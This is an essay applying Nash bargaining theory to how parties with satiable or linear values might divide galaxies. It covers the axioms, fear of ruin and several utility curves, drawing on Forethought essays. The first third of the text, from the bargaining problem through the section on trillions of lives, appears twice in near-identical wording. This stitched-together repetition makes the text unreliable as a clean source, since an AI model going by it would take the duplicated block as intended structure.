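# Risk aversion and satiable values in bargaining over cosmic resources

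## The bargaining problem and the parties to it

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. Economists mostly use it for wages, prices and trade. The same mathematics applies when people who disagree about what galaxies are for divide up those that humanity's descendants might one day settle. Some of these people would be content with a little, and others would want as much as they could get. According to a well-known theorem in bargaining theory, the party that gains less from each extra unit gets the smaller share.

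William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes an imaginary society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views. For them, a happy, prosperous and recognisable civilisation achieves nearly all the value possible. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so that twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. The two groups agree that the majority will turn the Milky Way into its common-sense utopia and the utilitarians will take every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could have had by its own standards.

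The shares are very unequal, since the majority in the example gets only one galaxy out of some 20 billion. That total comes from *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), which defines the "affectable universe" as the region that people starting from here could still influence. The expansion of space carries everything else away too fast. The region leaves out about 95 per cent of the galaxies now visible, but it still contains at least 10²¹ stars. *A Map of the Universe* has a similar figure, about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. If nine people in ten belonged to the majority, an equal division per head would give them 18 billion galaxies instead of one.

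By its own standards, the majority has lost almost nothing in this deal, and each further galaxy it took would deprive the utilitarians of a galaxy's worth of lives they care about. But someone in the majority could fairly object that the deal treats being easy to please as a reason for getting less. Forethought concludes from cases like this that a small fraction of all resources could achieve a nearly ideal future by the standards of many easily satisfied views, so people should make sure that fraction is set aside for them. That sets a minimum but leaves open how to divide the other 19,999,999,999 galaxies, and on whose terms.

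A party is modest if its values are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them fully or almost fully, or if it at least gains less and less from each extra unit. A resource-hungry party gains the same amount from every unit, however many it already has. Total utilitarians are the standard example, but a resource-hungry party need not be altruistic. Forethought also describes people who would want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. The bargain in the example is easy because one side is modest. Two resource-hungry parties with different ideals usually can't make such an easy bargain, because whatever one takes is a full loss to the other.

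### What Nash assumed

The example shows that a very unequal division can please both sides. It doesn't explain why they would choose that division over the thousands of others that would also please both. For this one needs a theory of which agreement two parties reach, and the standard one comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much the opportunity to make a deal should be worth to each of two people. He made them highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and he gave each full knowledge of what the other wants. (That last assumption is a generous one, since a party might do well to lie.)

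The theory needs a number for how much each party wants each outcome. Nash took his from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives the number from choices among gambles. A party's utility is set at 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting the whole affectable universe. The party then chooses between getting the Milky Way for certain and a gamble that gives it the whole affectable universe with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Its utility for the Milky Way is the value of *p* at which it is indifferent between the two. A modest party might refuse the gamble until *p* reached 99 per cent. A resource-hungry party that cares only about the number of galaxies would accept it whenever *p* exceeded one in 20 billion.

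The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choices they describe, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Because each party's scale is set separately, comparing two parties' utilities can't show which of them wants something more.

Every agreement the parties could make can be plotted as a point, with one party's utility on one axis and the other's on the other. These points form the feasible set. Nash also let the parties agree to lotteries between agreements, so every point on the straight line between two feasible points is feasible too. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties receive if they fail to agree, which Roth (1977) describes as the status quo in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. The feasible set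 and the disagreement point together make up a bargaining problem, and Nash's theory takes nothing else into account. The parties' merit and the correctness of their moral views play no part, and the number of people on each side matters only if it changes what would happen without a deal.

In the galaxy case, the disagreement point is far from obvious. Failure to agree could lead to a war that leaves both parties with nothing, a race in which each keeps whatever it reaches first, or a vote that the majority wins. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends sensitively on the distribution of power and on what would happen without agreement, and that these can change over time. Two parties who bargain early, while one is weak, may reach a quite different agreement than they would a century later.

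### The four axioms and the solution

Nash wrote down conditions that any reasonable bargaining outcome should meet and showed that only one rule meets them all. He did not model the negotiation itself. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) presents the conditions as four axioms.

Efficiency means the parties don't settle on one deal when both would prefer another available deal. Symmetry means that if swapping the parties' labels would leave the problem unchanged, both must get the same utility. Nash justified this by the parties' equal bargaining skill.

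Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the parties should choose the same deal even if some of the deals they would not have chosen are removed. Nash argued that if two people would settle on a certain deal from a large set, they should be willing to agree beforehand to consider only a smaller set that still includes it.

The remaining axiom is independence of the scale of utility. Re-expressing a party's utilities in other units must not change the agreement on who gets which galaxies. Nash did not number this axiom in his list because he had already built it into his notion of a utility function.

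The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. This agreement is the Nash solution. (Roth later showed that the efficiency axiom can give way to a requirement that each party come out ahead of the disagreement point, and the same rule follows.)

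The argument starts from the feasible point where the product of the parties' gains is largest. Scale independence lets us choose units so that each party's gain there is 1. No feasible point can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because the parties could mix a small chance of such a point into the deal at (1, 1) and raise the product above its maximum of 1. The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line where the gains sum to 2, and it fits inside a large square on that side that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge on the line. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would pick (1, 1). Removing the points that are not feasible leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the choice.

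Nash's barter example makes maximising the product of two parties' gains seem less odd. Bill and Jack own some small objects and value them differently. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56. Roughly speaking, the rule favours a change if it raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it cuts the other's. Keeping the ball would raise Bill's gain by a sixth but cut Jack's by a fifth, so Bill gives it up.

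In the most important baseline case, two parties divide one unit of resources, each has utility equal to the amount it receives, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first party takes a share *x*, the product of gains is *x*(1 − *x*). This product is 0.09 for a split of 10 to 90, 0.24 for a split of 40 to 60, and 0.25, its maximum, for an even split, so the parties divide the resources equally. Nash likewise concluded that people who bargain with money and value each pound equally make the same profit.

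The equal split depends on the disagreement point. Suppose the first party could keep a fifth of the resources without a deal, while the second would still get nothing. The product becomes (*x* − 0.2)(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.6. The first party keeps its fifth, and the two parties split the rest equally.

### Trillions of lives

Scale independence means that a party gains nothing in the bargain from having more at stake, which total utilitarians may find hard to accept. In the even-split example, the second party might be utilitarian and point out that its half of the universe would hold trillions upon trillions of happy lives, whereas the first party merely likes owning galaxies. Multiplying the second party's utility by a trillion to represent this makes the product of gains a trillion times *x*(1 − *x*), which is still largest at one half. Likewise, doubling all of Jack's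 utilities in Bill and Jack's case makes the two products 120 and 112, so the ball still changes hands.

The axiom is unobjectionable when only the units of utility change, but Volij and Winter point out that it requires more than its usual justification supports. They imagine two players dividing 50 poker chips, where each chip gives its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a dollar. The players take 25 chips each. If each chip is then worth a 2 per cent chance to the second player and still 1 per cent to the first, this changes what the players can win without rescaling anyone's utility. Yet the new problem has the same mathematical form as a rescaled version of the old one, so the axiom requires the same division, 25 chips each.

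Like the better chips, the utilitarians' trillions describe something real that Nash's rule ignores. A defender of the rule can reply that utilities built from one party's choices among gambles contain no information about whose stakes are larger, so the rule can't take that into account. I think this describes the model correctly, but it is hardly a reason to think that the stakes don't matter. The rule also ignores the modest party's stakes, so that party can't improve its share by pleading that its one galaxy is a matter of life and death.

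## The bargaining problem and the parties to it

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. Economists mostly use it for wages, prices and trade. The same mathematics applies when people who disagree about how to use galaxies have to divide the ones that humanity's descendants might one day settle. Some would be content with a little, and others would want as much as they could get. Under a well-known theorem, a party gets a smaller share if its gains from extra resources diminish faster.

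In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views. These people think a happy, prosperous civilisation of a recognisable kind achieves nearly all the value possible. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. The two groups agree that the majority will turn the Milky Way into its common-sense utopia and the utilitarians will take every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could have had by its own standards.

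The shares are extremely unequal. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the name "affectable universe" for the region that people starting from here could still influence; the expansion of space carries everything else away too fast. That region excludes about 95 per cent of the galaxies now visible but still contains some 20 billion, with at least 10²¹ stars. (*A Map of the Universe* gives a similar figure, about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass.) The majority in the example therefore gets one galaxy in 20 billion. If nine people in ten belong to the majority, an equal division per head would give them 18 billion galaxies instead of one.

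By its own standards, the majority has lost almost nothing under this deal, and every further galaxy it took would deprive the utilitarians of a galaxy's worth of lives that they care about. But somebody in the majority could fairly object that the deal gives them less because they are easy to please. Forethought concludes from cases like this that a small fraction of all resources could give many easily satisfied views a nearly ideal future, and that people should therefore aim to provide it. This sets a minimum but leaves open how to divide the other 19,999,999,999 galaxies.

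The majority is the modest party. Its values are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them fully or almost fully. The term "modest" also covers anyone who gains less and less from each extra unit. The resource-hungry party gains the same amount from every unit, however many it already has. Total utilitarians are the standard example, but a resource-hungry party need not be altruistic. Forethought also describes people who would want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. The bargain in the example is easy because one side is modest. Two resource-hungry parties with different ideals usually can't reach a deal that requires little sacrifice, because whatever one takes, the other loses in full.

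### What Nash assumed

The example shows that a very unequal division can please both sides. It doesn't explain why they would choose that division over all the others that would also please both. For this one needs a theory of which agreement two parties reach, and the standard one comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much the opportunity to make a deal should be worth to each of two people. He made them highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and he gave each full knowledge of what the other wants. (That last assumption is a generous one, since a party might do well to lie.)

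The theory needs a number for how much each party wants each outcome. Nash took his from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives the number from choices among gambles. His example is a Mr Smith who may get a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. To apply the method to galaxies, we set a party's utility at 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting everything, then offer it a choice between the Milky Way for certain and a gamble that gives it the whole affectable universe with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Its utility for the Milky Way is the value of *p* at which it finds the two options equally good. A modest party might refuse the gamble until *p* reached 99 per cent. A resource-hungry party that cares only about the number of galaxies would take the gamble at anything better than one in 20 billion.

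The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the choices they describe, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Because each party has its own scale, comparing two parties' utilities can't show which of them wants something more.

Each agreement the parties could make can be plotted as a point, with one party's utility on one axis and the other's on the other. These points form the feasible set. Nash let the parties choose between agreements by lottery, so if two points are feasible, every point on the straight line between them is feasible too. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties receive if they fail to agree, which Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes as the status quo. The feasible set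 and the disagreement point together make up a bargaining problem, and Nash's solution depends only on them. The parties' merit and the truth of their moral views don't affect it, and the number of people on each side matters only so far as it changes what would happen without a deal.

In the galaxy case, the disagreement point is far from obvious. Failure to agree could mean a war that leaves both parties with nothing, a race in which each keeps whatever it reaches first, or a vote that the majority wins. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends sensitively on the distribution of power and on what would happen without agreement, and that this can vary over time. Two parties who bargain while one is weak may reach a quite different outcome than they would a century later.

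### The four axioms and the solution

Nash wrote down conditions that any reasonable bargaining outcome should meet and showed that only one rule meets them all. He did not model the haggling itself. Volij and Winter (2002) state the conditions as four axioms in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*.

Efficiency requires that the parties not settle on a deal when another is available that both would prefer. Symmetry requires that they get the same utility when swapping their labels would leave the problem unchanged. Nash justified symmetry by the parties' equal bargaining skill.

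Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing deals the parties would not have chosen should not change which deal they choose. Nash defended this condition by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain deal from a large set should be willing to agree beforehand to consider only a smaller set that still contains it.

The remaining axiom is independence of the scale of utility. Expressing a party's utilities in different units must not change the agreement about who gets which galaxies. Nash did not number this axiom in his list because he had already built it into his definition of a utility function.

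The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. This agreement is the Nash solution. (Roth later showed that one can swap the efficiency axiom for a requirement that each party come out ahead of the disagreement point, and the same rule follows.) Nash wrote of it both as what rational people should expect and as a "fair bargain", which are different claims.

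The argument starts from the feasible point with the largest product of the parties' gains. Scale independence lets us choose units so that each party's gain there is exactly 1. No feasible point can then have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix a small chance of it into the deal at (1, 1) and raise the product above 1, which is the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge on the line where the gains sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). Removing the points that aren't feasible leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the choice.

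Nash's barter example makes maximising a product of gains seem less odd. Bill and Jack own some small objects and value them differently. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities that Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 rather than 17) but a smaller product (56). In effect, the rule compares percentage changes. Keeping the ball would raise Bill's gain by a sixth but cut Jack's by a fifth, so Bill gives it up.

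In the baseline case for dividing resources, two parties divide one unit, each has utility equal to the amount they receive, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first party takes a share *x*, the product of gains is *x*(1 − *x*). This product is 0.09 for a split of 10 to 90, 0.24 for 40 to 60, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for an even split, so the parties divide the unit equally. Nash likewise concluded that people who bargain with money and value each pound equally make equal profits.

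The equal split depends on the disagreement point. If the first party could keep a fifth of the resources without a deal, while the second would get nothing, the product becomes (*x* − 0.2)(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.6. The first party keeps its fifth, and the two share the rest equally.

### Trillions of lives

Scale independence means that a party gains no advantage from having more at stake, which total utilitarians may find hard to accept. If the second party in the even split is utilitarian, its delegates could point out that their half of the universe would hold trillions upon trillions of happy lives, whereas the first party merely likes owning galaxies. Multiplying the second party's utility by a trillion to reflect this makes the product of gains a trillion times *x*(1 − *x*), which is still largest at one half. Likewise, doubling all of Jack's utilities in his bargain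 with Bill makes the two products 120 and 112, so the ball still changes hands.

The axiom should be uncontroversial when it covers only a change in the units of utility, but Volij and Winter point out that it implies more than its usual justification supports. They imagine two players dividing 50 poker chips, where each chip gives its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a dollar. The players take 25 chips each. In a second case, each chip gives the second player a 2 per cent chance, while the first player's chips are unchanged. This changes what the players can win without changing the units of anybody's utility. Yet the new problem has the same mathematical form as the old one with its units changed, so the axiom still requires a division of 25 chips each.

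The utilitarians' trillions, like the better chips, are real but make no difference to the Nash solution. A defender of the rule can reply that utilities built from one party's choices among gambles contain no information about whose stakes are larger, so the rule has nothing to weigh. That describes the model correctly, but it is hardly a reason to think that the stakes don't matter. The same limit applies to the modest party, which can't improve its share by pleading that its one galaxy is a matter of life and death.

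Changing the units of utility doesn't change the shape of a party's utility curve, the function that gives its utility for each amount of resources. Suppose half the universe is 50 per cent as good as all of it for the utilitarians, and 99 per cent as good for the modest party. If getting nothing counts as zero utility, these percentages are the same in any units. With the disagreement point fixed, the Nash solution depends only on such percentages.

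### The central result

When two parties divide something that carries no risk, the Nash solution gives a party a smaller share the more risk-averse it is. A party is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. The modest party is risk-averse almost by definition, since a party that finds one galaxy nearly enough will not stake it on a chance of a billion more. Satiable values are therefore enough to make a party risk-averse in this sense, even if it is not timid.

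Accounts differ slightly on who first proved that a bargainer's risk aversion helps the opponent. Volij and Winter rank this among the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature. Their list of sources begins with Yakar Kannai's *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (1977), followed by Roth's book-length treatment, *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979). Rausser and Simon's *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016) credits the first formal statements to Roth's book and a 1981 paper by Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler, and mentions Kannai only in a note. The 1981 theorem shows that if one bargainer is replaced by another who is more risk-averse over the whole range of outcomes, the unchanged opponent does better.

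Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, tie the result to riskless outcomes, such as the division of commodities, and find that it can fail when the possible outcomes are themselves gambles. Distant galaxies may well be gambles because, as Forethought remarks, even a very advanced society might be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled one.

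## Describing a value system by a utility curve

Nash's rule requires a utility curve for each party, but people start with wishes, such as for humanity to last, for animals to stop suffering, or to live for a thousand years. Someone has to turn these wishes into curves before the rule can be applied, and two reasonable attempts at the same wish can produce very different shapes.

### Reasons to take the sure half

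Suppose a party can have half the affectable universe for certain or toss a coin for all of it. Taking the sure half makes sense if the second half would add less value than the first. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that it often would, because people can satisfy their most important concerns first. In his example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, might care most about the diversity of species and about big, majestic animals, and least about preserving huge numbers of termites.

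A party might also take the sure half because it dislikes gambling. It could value the 20-billionth galaxy as much as the first and still refuse to toss a coin for all of them, because it can't bear the risk of ending with nothing.

Both of these differ from the claim that value has an upper bound, though people often confuse them with it. If value is bounded, the gains from extra resources must eventually shrink. But gains can shrink forever without value being bounded, as they do if utility is the square root of resources, and a bound can be so far away that it makes no practical difference.

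Since utility comes only from choices among gambles, expected utility theory has a single curve for diminishing value and dislike of risk. Take two people who each find a quarter of the universe exactly as good as a coin toss for all of it. One thinks the later galaxies matter less, and the other is simply frightened of losing. Both get a utility of 0.5 for a quarter, and if they also agree about every other gamble, they have the same curve throughout. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to be cautious about money, likewise treats risk aversion in resources as the diminishing marginal utility of resources. (Rival theories by John Quiggin and Lara Buchak describe the attitude to risk separately.)

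The Nash solution is the same for both people, but they could have different complaints about it. One gives up later galaxies because they add little, and so loses little, while the frightened one gives up galaxies that matter as much as any others.

### Four modest curves

Four curves cover most of the shapes that a modest party's values might have. In each, *x* is the party's share of the total, which is set to 1. All four are concave, meaning that each equal increase in the share adds no more utility than the one before, and at some point adds less.

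The square root curve, √*x*, is the mildest. Quadrupling the party's share doubles its utility.

The logarithmic curve, ln(1 + 1,000,000*x*), suits a party that cares about the order of magnitude of its resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with a plain logarithm, in which a 50 per cent chance of 10,000 units, and otherwise 1 unit, is as good as a sure 100, because going from 1 to 100 is the same hundredfold step as going from 100 to 10,000. But the plain logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a party with that curve would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing. Adding 1 inside the bracket removes this problem. With the adjusted curve, a thousandth of the universe gives the party half the utility of having everything, a hundredth gives it two thirds, and a tenth gives it five sixths.

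On the smoothly saturating curve, 1 − e^(−100*x*), utility approaches a bound of 1, and each extra hundredth of the universe closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because a party's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it already owns.

The capped curve, min(*x*/0.01, 1), rises in a straight line until the party has 1% of all resources, then stays flat. The party is risk-neutral about gambles that never take it above 1%, so it is indifferent between a 50% chance of getting 1% and a guaranteed 0.5%.

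A party's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure share it would consider exactly as good as the gamble. The certainty equivalent for a 50 per cent chance of everything and otherwise nothing is a quick measure of how modest the party is. The table gives this for each curve, along with the figure for a 99 per cent chance of everything. It also gives the party's satisfaction with a hundredth of the universe, which is its utility from that share as a fraction of its utility from receiving everything.

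| Curve | Satisfaction with a share of 0.01 | Sure share as good as a 50% chance of everything | Sure share as good as a 99% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| Smoothly saturating | 0.63 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| Capped | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |

The constants in these formulas are only convenient choices. A hundredth of the affectable universe is 200 million galaxies, so even the capped party wants far more than a majority that would be happy with the Milky Way. That majority's curve might have the same shape, with the cap at one 20-billionth of the affectable universe.

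### Why one answer is not enough

The logarithmic party is very afraid of ending up with nothing, but it always wants more. It would trade a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe for a thousandth of it for certain, so it looks the most modest of the four parties if that is the only question asked. To give up a 99 per cent chance, however, it would want 87 per cent of the universe for certain, whereas the capped party would still want slightly less than 1 per cent.

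Neither of these two parties is more risk-averse than the other in the sense the theorem about bargaining shares requires, which is that one party's utility is a concave transformation of the other's. If it were, the more risk-averse party's certainty equivalent would never be the higher of the two for any gamble, but here the order reverses between 50 and 99 per cent.

Two parties can also give the same answer about a gamble and have different curves. A party with utility *x*^0.131 agrees with the capped party that a sure share of 0.005 is as good as a coin toss for everything or nothing. But with a share of 0.01, the capped party is fully satisfied and the other is only about 55 per cent satisfied. Drawing a party's curve therefore requires asking about many different gambles and relying on the party to answer honestly.

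### Which outlook has which curve

A capped curve fits an egoist who wants one long and pleasant life well, because a single person can only use so many stars. The cap would be far below a hundredth of cosmic resources. But this depends heavily on the egoist wanting only one life. Forethought points out that somebody could value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. That egoist has a linear curve and would use up galaxies as fast as any utilitarian.

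A simple model gives the smoothly saturating curve for someone who wants above all that humanity survive. Suppose this person's share is enough for *n* settlements, each with a small, independent chance *q* of lasting. The chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is very close to 1 − e^(−*qn*). This person simply wants the highest chance of survival and doesn't dislike gambling as such, but they are still very risk-averse about galaxies because the first settlements add far more to that chance than later ones.

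Moral views about the whole future are harder to describe with a utility curve. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, values futures by the same kind of gamble that Nash used for goods. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, counts as 1. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series written with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. In an illustrative table, this utopia has a value of 0.8 on two views with an upper bound and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Someone with either bounded view would risk the utopia for a chance at the best future, with extinction as the alternative, only if that chance were above 80 per cent. On the unbounded view, any chance above one in 10,000 would be enough. A strictly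 linear view would give the utopia an even lower value, since it values the whole Milky Way at only one 20-billionth.

Someone who finds all three views equally likely might average the numbers and value the utopia at 0.533. MacAskill warns that this average depends on the arbitrary choice to set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. An undecided party can therefore partly choose its own curve, which is awkward if its share of resources depends on that curve.

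Total utilitarianism has a linear utility curve because the universe is much the same everywhere at very large scales, so twice as many galaxies can hold about twice as many happy lives. MacAskill allows for exceptions, such as utilitarians who might try to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. They would fund the most promising method first and less promising ones later, so their gains from extra resources could diminish steeply.

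A few value systems have utility curves that bend upward. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of having everything, so it would prefer a 50 per cent chance of getting everything. Its answer to the 50 per cent question is about 0.71. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, and MacAskill considers such views very implausible.

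### When a bounded view is linear in practice

According to MacAskill, it is usually a mistake to give a bounded moral view a saturating or capped curve. If the bound applies to the value of the universe as a whole, humanity can move the total along only a tiny stretch of the curve, because the universe is far larger than the part humanity can reach and probably contains many alien civilisations. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, the curve 1 − e^(−0.01*x*) has an upper bound, but a party with this curve would want a guaranteed share of about 0.499 in place of a coin toss for everything, while a linear party would want 0.5.

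The curve bends noticeably only if the bound applies to the difference that humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. MacAskill thinks such views have serious problems. Someone who holds one can prefer a prospect to an alternative that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. This may be a good reason not to adopt the view, but it has no direct effect on the bargain, since the Nash solution does not depend on whether a party's moral view is true.

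A party whose values have a low bound can still be hard to satisfy. Many people would count good and bad things separately, with a bound on each. Suppose that on such a view one solar system of happy people gets more than halfway to the bound on good, and one solar system of misery gets equally far towards the bound on bad. MacAskill considers a civilisation spread over 10²² stars that uses one part in 10²² of its resources for something terrible. The misery adds up to a solar system's worth, so this future achieves less than half the possible value. A party with this view might need very few galaxies for itself and still care enormously about what happens in everyone else's, which a utility curve over its own share doesn't show.

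### Whether wealth straightens the curve

Most people want several things at once, and some of these wants are satisfied sooner than others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a person whose utility is the square root of the dollars they spend on basic goods, plus 0.025 for each dollar they spend on simulations of themselves. (The model also gives a tiny weight to a good that everyone values.) When the person already spends *b* dollars on basics, an extra dollar adds 1/(2√*b*) to their utility. This falls to 0.025 at $400, so they spend their first $400 on basics and every dollar after that on simulations. A person with these values therefore acts like a party with square root utility if they have $300, and like one with linear utility if they have a trillion dollars.

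Forethought concludes that if very rich people have any linear preferences, those preferences will mostly determine their spending. The timing of a bargain could then matter a lot. If people with such mixed values bargained now, they might get most of what they want from the goods that satisfy them quickly. If they waited until they were rich, their remaining wants would be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

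But what a party uses most of its resources for may not be what gives it most of its satisfaction. Suppose a hundredth of the universe gives a party 90 per cent of its maximum satisfaction, and the remaining 10 per cent rises in a straight line with everything else it gets. If it received the whole universe, it would use 99 per cent of it for its linear goal. Its answer to the 50 per cent question would still be only about 0.0056, because its curve from nothing to everything is sharply bent.

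Spending also might not shift in this way. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vast wealth won't make people much more generous. It is even weaker evidence about linearity, because selfish wants can be insatiable too. Someone who wants more galactic art installations than a rival has will keep buying as long as the rival does.

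Forethought also notes that people today tend to spend fixed fractions of their money on themselves and on good causes, and hardly adjust when they learn that a cause is unusually cheap to help. This pattern doesn't determine their utility curve. Someone who always spends 94 per cent on themselves and 6 per cent on causes might have utility *s*^0.94 × *c*^0.06, where *s* and *c* are the two amounts. At fixed prices, that doubles whenever their wealth doubles, so it is linear in wealth. The logarithm of the same formula gives a logarithmic curve but leads to the same purchases, so only their choices among gambles could distinguish the two.

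Resources may also move to parties with linear curves without anyone changing their mind. Forethought expects people with concave curves to trade away risky claims on distant space for safe resources near Earth, which would leave most of the total with people who don't mind the risk.

Reflection could change people's values. Forethought suggests that people with superintelligent advisers may become much more likely to adopt linear views, and arguments such as MacAskill's case against low bounds might persuade them. But linear views have implications that many people find unappealing, such as that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

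Partly to avoid conclusions like this, MacAskill has been working with the philosopher Christian Tarsney on an alternative. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft of that work, starts from the appeal of total utilitarianism but holds that near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value. The number of kinds of good experience is limited, so total value is bounded, and Forethought points out that a gamble with a tiny chance of success therefore can't have unlimited expected value. But value grows roughly linearly until there are many very similar experiences, and each experience takes up only a very small part of the space of possible ones. Whether 20 billion galaxies are enough to flatten the curve depends on how many kinds of good experience are possible, which nobody knows.

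## Calculating the Nash division

Once a modest party has a utility curve, finding its share takes a few lines of algebra. The simplest case has one resource that the parties can divide in any proportion. The opponent is resource-hungry, so its utility is just its share, and both parties have zero utility if they fail to agree. (Matters change if the fallback is a gamble.) If the modest party takes a share *x* and has the utility curve *u*, with *u*(0) = 0, the product of gains is

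*u*(*x*) × (1 − *x*).

Giving the modest party slightly more raises the first factor and lowers the second. Per unit transferred, the product gains *u*′(*x*)(1 − *x*), where *u*′(*x*) is the slope of the curve at *x*, and loses *u*(*x*). At the maximum the gain and the loss are equal, and dividing both by the slope gives

*u*(*x*)/*u*′(*x*) = 1 − *x*.

On a smooth concave curve, the left side rises with *x* because utility grows while the slope doesn't. The right side falls as *x* rises, so the two sides are equal at only one share, which is the Nash solution.

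### Fear of ruin

The ratio on the left is called the party's fear of ruin. Kurz and Aumann introduced it in *Power and Taxes* (1977), a study of how much a voting majority can tax everyone else. After a conversation with the economist Kenneth Arrow, they interpreted it as a person's attitude towards risking a fortune.

In *Fear of Ruin*, Foncel and Treich (2005) explain the concept in terms of insurance. Suppose somebody owns an amount *w* and has a small probability *p* of losing all of it. They would pay at most about *p* × *u*(*w*)/*u*′(*w*) to remove the risk, so fear of ruin is the most they would pay per unit of probability. For a party with linear utility, this is *w*, so the party would pay no more than its average loss, while a risk-averse party would pay more.

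How much a party would give up to avoid a risk depends heavily on which of the previous section's curves describes its values. Suppose a party owns half the affectable universe and has a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. To remove the risk, a linear party would give up 0.5 per cent of the universe, the square root party 1 per cent, and the logarithmic party about 6 per cent. The smoothly saturating party would give up 45 per cent and keep only 5 per cent, because 5 per cent is nearly all it wants. The capped party would give up 49 per cent.

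In a negotiation, ruin means that the talks collapse. A party that holds out for a slightly better deal risks everything it has provisionally won, and a party with more fear of ruin is less willing to take that risk. At an equal split, a linear party would accept about a 2 per cent chance of collapse to gain another hundredth of the resources, but a square root party would accept only about 1 per cent, so the linear party can push harder. When the square root party's share has fallen to a third, each would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent for the same gain. The right side of the condition, 1 − *x*, is the linear party's fear of ruin, so the Nash solution is the division at which both parties have the same fear of ruin.

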